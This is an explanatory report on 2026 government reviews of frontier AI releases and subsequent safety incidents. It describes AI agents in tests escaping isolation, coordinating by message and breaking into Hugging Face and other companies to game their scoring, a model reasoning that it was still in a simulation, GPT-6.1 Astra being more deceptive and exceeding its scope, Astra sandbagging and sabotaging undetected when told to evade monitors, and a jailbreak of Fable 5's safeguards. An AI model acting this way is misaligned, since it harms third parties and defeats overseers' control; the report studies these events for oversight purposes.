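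Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft had already ruled this out.

The May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly postponed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Morrison Foerster mentions concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, adds in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry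 officials had wanted only 14 days. These accounts explain why the administration shortened the period, but not why it settled on 30 days.

The pace of releases gave the companies a reasonable argument against a 90-day review. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A laboratory on that schedule could have its next model ready while the government was still testing the last one. Thirty days is still long enough for the EU code's 20 business days, if the developer offers the full period.

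The White House also issued a national-security memorandum that week. R&D World's report on the memorandum mentions no deadline for adopting new models, and the order sets none. Officials did have 30 days to issue guidance that would, among other things, help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government intervened in two releases before that date, so it had no settled procedure for either.

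### Claude Fable 5, withdrawn after three days

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

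On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a government order that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. According to the company's statement, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. A customer that had moved to Fable 5 within three days could go back to its old model if it had kept the old setup.

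The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code that showed how an attacker could exploit it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and it argued that Amazon's technique had unlocked only requests of this kind. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Its comparison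 also covers only the examples in Amazon's report and can't rule out that a similar technique would unlock something worse.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic described no change to Fable 5's underlying model, but a customer that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June had good reason to test it again in July, because Opus 4.8 might now answer some of its coding requests.

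According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were also that strong, it is unclear what danger the suspension averted.

The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days, but at first only on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there.

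The more lasting effect may be on later models. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, with help from its technical staff. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, this testing would happen before broad release. If testers found a bypass like Amazon's at that stage, the developer could fix it without cutting off any users.

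### GPT-5.6, limited before its public release

Before GPT-5.6 was available to the public, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

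The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved the companies' participation. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that officials saw the list but had no veto.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government had forced its main rival to withdraw a model, so refusing may have looked unattractive. But Axios' source said OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before the withdrawal.

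Much of the testing OpenAI has described started well before the preview. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organizations received access on 3 June, 36 days before public release, and tested the safeguards for more than a month. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without changes for each one. OpenAI showed them its safety monitor's reasoning about each conversation, which real attackers cannot see. The company says that before launch it fixed everything they found.

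OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely weakened the model. With blocking on, the attack succeeded in 10% of tasks at first and in none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had already reported the 700,000 hours when it announced the preview, so it had done this search by 26 June.

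UK AISI's results were less reassuring. In every round, its testers found universal jailbreaks that worked for hacking tasks, often within hours and without seeming to weaken the model's skills. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones when the model was released.

The review during the 13-day preview may well have improved the safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell which improvements came from it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had agreed to a wide release after CAISI did more testing and officials met the company. Reuters could not immediately verify the approval (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 9 July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration.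 Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes him but does not list the changes. The system card has separate sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research but none on CAISI's, and its account of red teaming does not date individual fixes.

OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards got in the way of ordinary work. Twenty companies can reveal common problems, but they are a narrow sample of ChatGPT's users. The preview may even have been narrower than the testing before it. One software executive said he had been trying the model for months, and another complained about the period when he had lost access to it.

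| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 9 June | 9 July |
| Government action | Export control order three days after release | Request to limit access before release |
| Restricted period | 19 days without public access | 13 days with about 20 companies |
| Testing in that period | Amazon's technique on other models, CAISI's check of the new safeguards | CAISI's tests, further red teaming, use by partners |
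| Reported result | New classifier, more harmless requests blocked | "Many changes", details not published |

Both interventions were about hacking, so customers had to assess other risks themselves. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Sol also scored lower than GPT-5.5 on a test of leaving users' changes intact (0.83 versus 0.88). A company whose agents edit shared files would need to test for both problems.

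### Who should get a model first

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration argued a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Mozilla's repairs are good evidence that defenders can use a head start. UK AISI's results also support early testing, because a determined attacker might find some of the same jailbreaks after release. But although 13 days is enough to block particular jailbreaks, it is far too short to repair most of the software that a new model might attack.

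OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders and foreign partners, and should not become the long-term default. Altman told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI has a financial interest in objecting, since it loses sales while it waits, but its point about defenders is serious. A hospital software supplier that is not on the list can't use the model to check its code, though the patients who depend on that software may be as exposed as a large technology company's customers.

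Government selection also gives officials a way to reward companies they like. TechSpot reported that the criteria for choosing GPT-5.6's early customers were unclear, so an excluded company could not know whether it had failed a security requirement or was out of favour. Anthropic's selection of partners for Mythos Preview raises a similar problem, because a private company decided which defenders got a head start. Publishing the selection criteria would help in both cases.

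The Fable 5 suspension makes the order's framework look less voluntary than its wording suggests. The order's statement about licensing applies to the framework itself and doesn't limit the powers agencies already have under other laws. The government used export controls against Fable 5, and a developer deciding whether to share its next model knows that it could do so again. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), published by the law firm Skadden soon after the order, had already suggested that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

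Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily somebody could find out about it

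By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, the government could have explained why it thought Fable 5 was dangerous enough to suspend, and Anthropic could have disputed particular scores. But some of the companies drafting the scale are developers that would benefit from low scores, so someone else should probably do the scoring.

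### A secret standard

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed a freedom of information request for the government's review framework and then sued to obtain it. The government produced 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was blacked out. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and leads to mistakes that openness could prevent. She expected to agree soon on a schedule for further documents.

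There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Attackers could learn from published hacking tasks, and developers could train their models on them. But the government could still publish who makes the decision, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan Liu (9 October 2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it. Nobody outside the process can catch a technical error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, so a regional electricity company could see whether it qualified and, if not, what it lacked.

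The research centres would have no financial stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on the developers for money. But they do depend on government agencies, including some whose work they would be checking, so they would be better at finding a flawed benchmark than at resisting pressure from a minister. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money. If the assessor needed ten of the 30 days and could not work alongside the government's own testers, those testers would lose a third of their time.

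Publishing criteria for choosing trusted partners would take fewer resources and would not delay any test. It would also address more of the complaints about GPT-5.6's preview, which were mainly about who got access.

### Early review and fast military use

The government wanted time with new models before release, and it also wanted its military to be able to deploy them within 30 days after release. These periods are consecutive, so their timing doesn't conflict. GPT-5.6's outside testers started 36 days before public release, so if the military had used its full 30 days, there would have been 66 days for testing in total. The NSA takes part in both processes and could begin checking a model for military networks as soon as it first sees the model.

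The two policies may even encourage earlier testing. The military's 30 days start at public release, so a supplier can spend an extra month testing before then without missing the target, but would probably miss it if it did that testing afterwards.

The June order's review and the military's deadline could conflict if officials treat the review as a substitute for testing the system that an office will use. The review would measure whether a model is good at hacking. A military office needs to know whether the model summarizes its reports correctly and leaves its files alone. If the office assumes that a reviewed model is ready for use, it may skip the system test to meet the deadline. If the office receives the reviewers' findings and an early copy of the model, it can start that test weeks sooner. The order tells officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers where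 appropriate, but does not mention sharing them with the offices that will use the model.

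## July to December 2026: incidents during testing and pauses before release

The government reviews of June 2026 covered models that were about to reach customers. In July, a model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out much of an attack on another company during an internal test. A review tied to a release date would not have covered that model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of how well several models could hack, run with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to customers' models. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to get online and leave messages for one another. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got login details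 for its messaging system. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. It attributes most of the activity to a research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack.

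The attack did not help the agents' scores. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and at least some were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks had found a way to cheat, but expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained that way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check for this kind of cheating. Removing the impossible tasks beforehand might have eliminated much of the reason for the attack without making the test longer.

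In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and getting online, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. OpenAI connected them to the intrusion on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. It already used software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but not on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

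These events overlapped with the release of GPT-5.6. On 9 July, the day OpenAI opened that model to the public after a restricted preview, an agent in the test broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. The preview had given officials and partners time to examine GPT-5.6, but during that time a different model, which would never be released to customers, was already causing harm elsewhere.

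GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. A Redwood researcher's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), attributes roughly 5% of the activity to this model. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had in production at the time and concluded they would have prevented the incident.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that conclusion in public. METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned fixes, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also admits that, while drafting the report, it considered that a company might stop inviting outsiders after a serious incident. It stands by its findings, which concern how the agents behaved.

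### Anthropic finds three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

| Model | What happened | Did the model stop once it saw signs that the target was real? |
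|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data | No, in any of four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and took a security company's login details | No, it persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, but only after the break-in |

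Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests, had left the connection open, so the models got online without escaping from a closed environment. The earliest incidents took place in April, at least 85 days before Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents either.

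In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, also attributes them to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. By then, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in an AISI test that deliberately gave the model internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

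Running the same audits for longer might therefore have made little difference. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a badly configured hacking task with no permitted solution.

Training may have contributed to the incidents. Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before that training and several public Claude models. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training fully explains the real incidents, but the experiment is a good reason to check exercises for ways to cheat before training starts, months before any outside tester would normally see the model.

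### What the pauses were for

Both companies paused some of their work after the incidents. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, or tests in which models use tools.

| Company and period in 2026 | What it held back | What it did with the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Cyber tests, with outside tests of unreleased models resuming by 31 August | Added real-time monitoring, strengthened isolation, wrote rules for outside testers |
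| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Higher-risk training exercises for unreleased models | Built monitoring for training, began manual reviews |
| OpenAI, two weeks after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Secured research systems, extended monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | Ran smaller experiments, checked safeguards, set new security requirements |
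| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet new security controls | Moved the work to more secure systems |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | Prepared further safeguards |

The companies used these pauses mostly for engineering, and they set conditions for ending several of them. OpenAI restarted its largest run once the new requirements were in place. Some of Anthropic's riskiest exercises were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Such conditions suit the problem better than a fixed number of days, but the company that wants to resume also decides whether it has met them.

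Anthropic had paused work before the incidents became known. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. Anthropic says that human reviewers still sometimes dismissed valid warnings and that flawed exercises stayed in use.

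The new rules for outside testers also affect how much they can do in a short access period. Anthropic asks them to keep tests offline by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that tasks are solvable and watch runs as they happen. Evaluators can prepare many of these precautions in advance. But Anthropic also asks them to have the new model itself look for weaknesses in the isolation first, ideally at length. A tester with only three working days, as UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, would lose part of that time to this check unless the developer gave access earlier.

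### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release in 27 days

On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule this out. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model both during development and at release.

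Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of hacking risks. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that before then, in tests against a hardened browser and operating system, Astra had found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI had also trained it to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

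OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems when it got stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to the model's training, and cautioned that an absence of failures does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

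In simulations, UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized software supply-chain attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Both results can be true because the tests put the model in different situations, but customers shouldn't take the improvement on OpenAI's test as a general assurance.

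The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get access "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the riskiest abilities, the most advanced hacking features, to a small group of testers for longer. This avoided delaying the wider release, but some defenders of computer systems had to wait for the tools they most wanted.

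OpenAI first released the model 27 days after the warning, with only 18 weekdays between the two dates. A developer could therefore go from first suspecting a Critical capability to releasing the model in less than the EU code's 20 business days. The 27 days do not measure how long the warning delayed the release, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date and some of the work would have been necessary without the warning.

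Astra's safeguards also gave customers a new kind of interruption to test for. OpenAI monitors the model whenever it uses tools for a customer, and the monitor can stop a task it flags as unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task started through the API stops without that option. OpenAI warns that the monitor can also stop legitimate work, especially long-running tasks. A company that wants Astra to update thousands of records overnight should therefore check what happens if the task stops halfway.

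### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld after internal tests

On 28 September, less than a month after Astra's debut, OpenAI said it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. It had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope.

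thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. It would also go ahead without asking permission and sometimes use outside services when this might be unsafe. Customers would have had trouble catching the first fault, because a user who relies on an agent's report of its own work may never look at the work itself.

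OpenAI acted on these test results, whereas it had not acted on the warning about GPT-4o in 2025. It planned to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6, so the delay gave the company time to correct the behaviour. By 24 November, 57 days after the announcement, Palantir was offering GPT-6.2 Astra to its commercial customers. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI built that model from the same base.

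A separate incident had already stopped work on other models. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. This was far quicker than in July, but OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff took about five times as long as that limit.

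OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The pause apparently did not cover models already on sale, because on 29 September OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to that model's system card. OpenAI has not announced when the pause ended. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes tests in which teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems, so at least some of the work had resumed by then. OpenAI now thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access.

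### Review before employees get a model

Under OpenAI's November rules, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. For Astra, OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI does not say how long that period was. The clearest published figure for the length of a review before wide internal use is therefore 24 hours, from Anthropic's February check of Mythos Preview, which missed the most worrying behaviour.

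A review before internal use can catch a fault before thousands of employees give the model access to their files. But the July break-ins happened earlier, during evaluations, so preventing a repeat depends more on isolation and monitoring during research. A longer wait before internal use might even increase the risk if the company used the time to run more tests in badly isolated systems.

### Safeguards without a fixed testing period

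Several remedies proposed in 2026 can work at any point in a model's development, so they don't depend on how many days remain before release.

| Remedy | Who has committed to it | Is it binding? | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators based inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI | No | METR has made temporary visits, but the start of a permanent arrangement is unclear |
| Safety cases before training continues | OpenAI | No, company policy | Partly |
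| Outside audits | Six companies, under the White House accord | No | Unclear |
| Monitoring during training and use | OpenAI and Anthropic | No, company policy | Yes |

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed permanent outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model through training and see incidents that never become public. How much an evaluator sees depends heavily on access, as METR's investigation at OpenAI shows. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. A team with three days and one fixed set of transcripts could not have gone back for the missing records.

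Safety cases, which are used in aviation and nuclear power, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Companies would then decide whether to proceed at many points during training instead of at the end. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework, though by November it said it had introduced them. thezvi thinks full implementation would put the company far ahead of current practice but may still not be enough. Much depends on who can reject a safety case, and for now the reviewers answer to OpenAI or to its foundation's board.

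The White House accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine a company's controls between releases, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it alone can't hold back a model. EU law has more force because the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August. Following the code of practice is one way to meet those duties, so its 20-business-day figure has some legal significance.

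Monitoring is further along than the other remedies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires it for all training and tests with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. When a model tries to escape a test environment, Anthropic's version blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

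Much of this monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI had not found the same evasion in normal use, but the results of these adversarial tests are still a strong reason to keep testing models before release even when monitoring is in place.

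### The case against slowing down

CBS News reported that President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, pointed to AI's economic benefits and called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, spoke of "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, agreed that caution was warranted but thought the companies should manage the risks themselves. Other opponents argue that restricting research could let China overtake the United States.

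The laboratories acknowledge that delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI says its pauses significantly delayed its research, and it expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon. If so, each month defenders wait for a model like Astra leaves them one month less to repair software before attackers have something similar.

Events in the autumn partly support Sacks's position, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without a government order and its monitoring caught the September incident within minutes. Events in the spring and summer count against it, since OpenAI failed to act on warnings from May and Anthropic overlooked break-ins for months. Hugging Face and the other victims had no say in how carefully the companies ran their tests. Trump's word "hoax" refers to the danger to humanity as a whole. These incidents do not prove that danger,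 but smaller harms have already happened.

The argument about China is stronger against a long pause by American companies alone than against two weeks spent securing a research system. Competition between the American companies may be a more immediate obstacle. thezvi noted that the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position with Claude Opus 5.5, and urged Anthropic to respond by holding back its next large model. Nothing obliged Anthropic to do so. Anthropic distinguishes between one company's decision to slow down and an industry-wide process, and wants a lawful, verifiable mechanism for the second. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.
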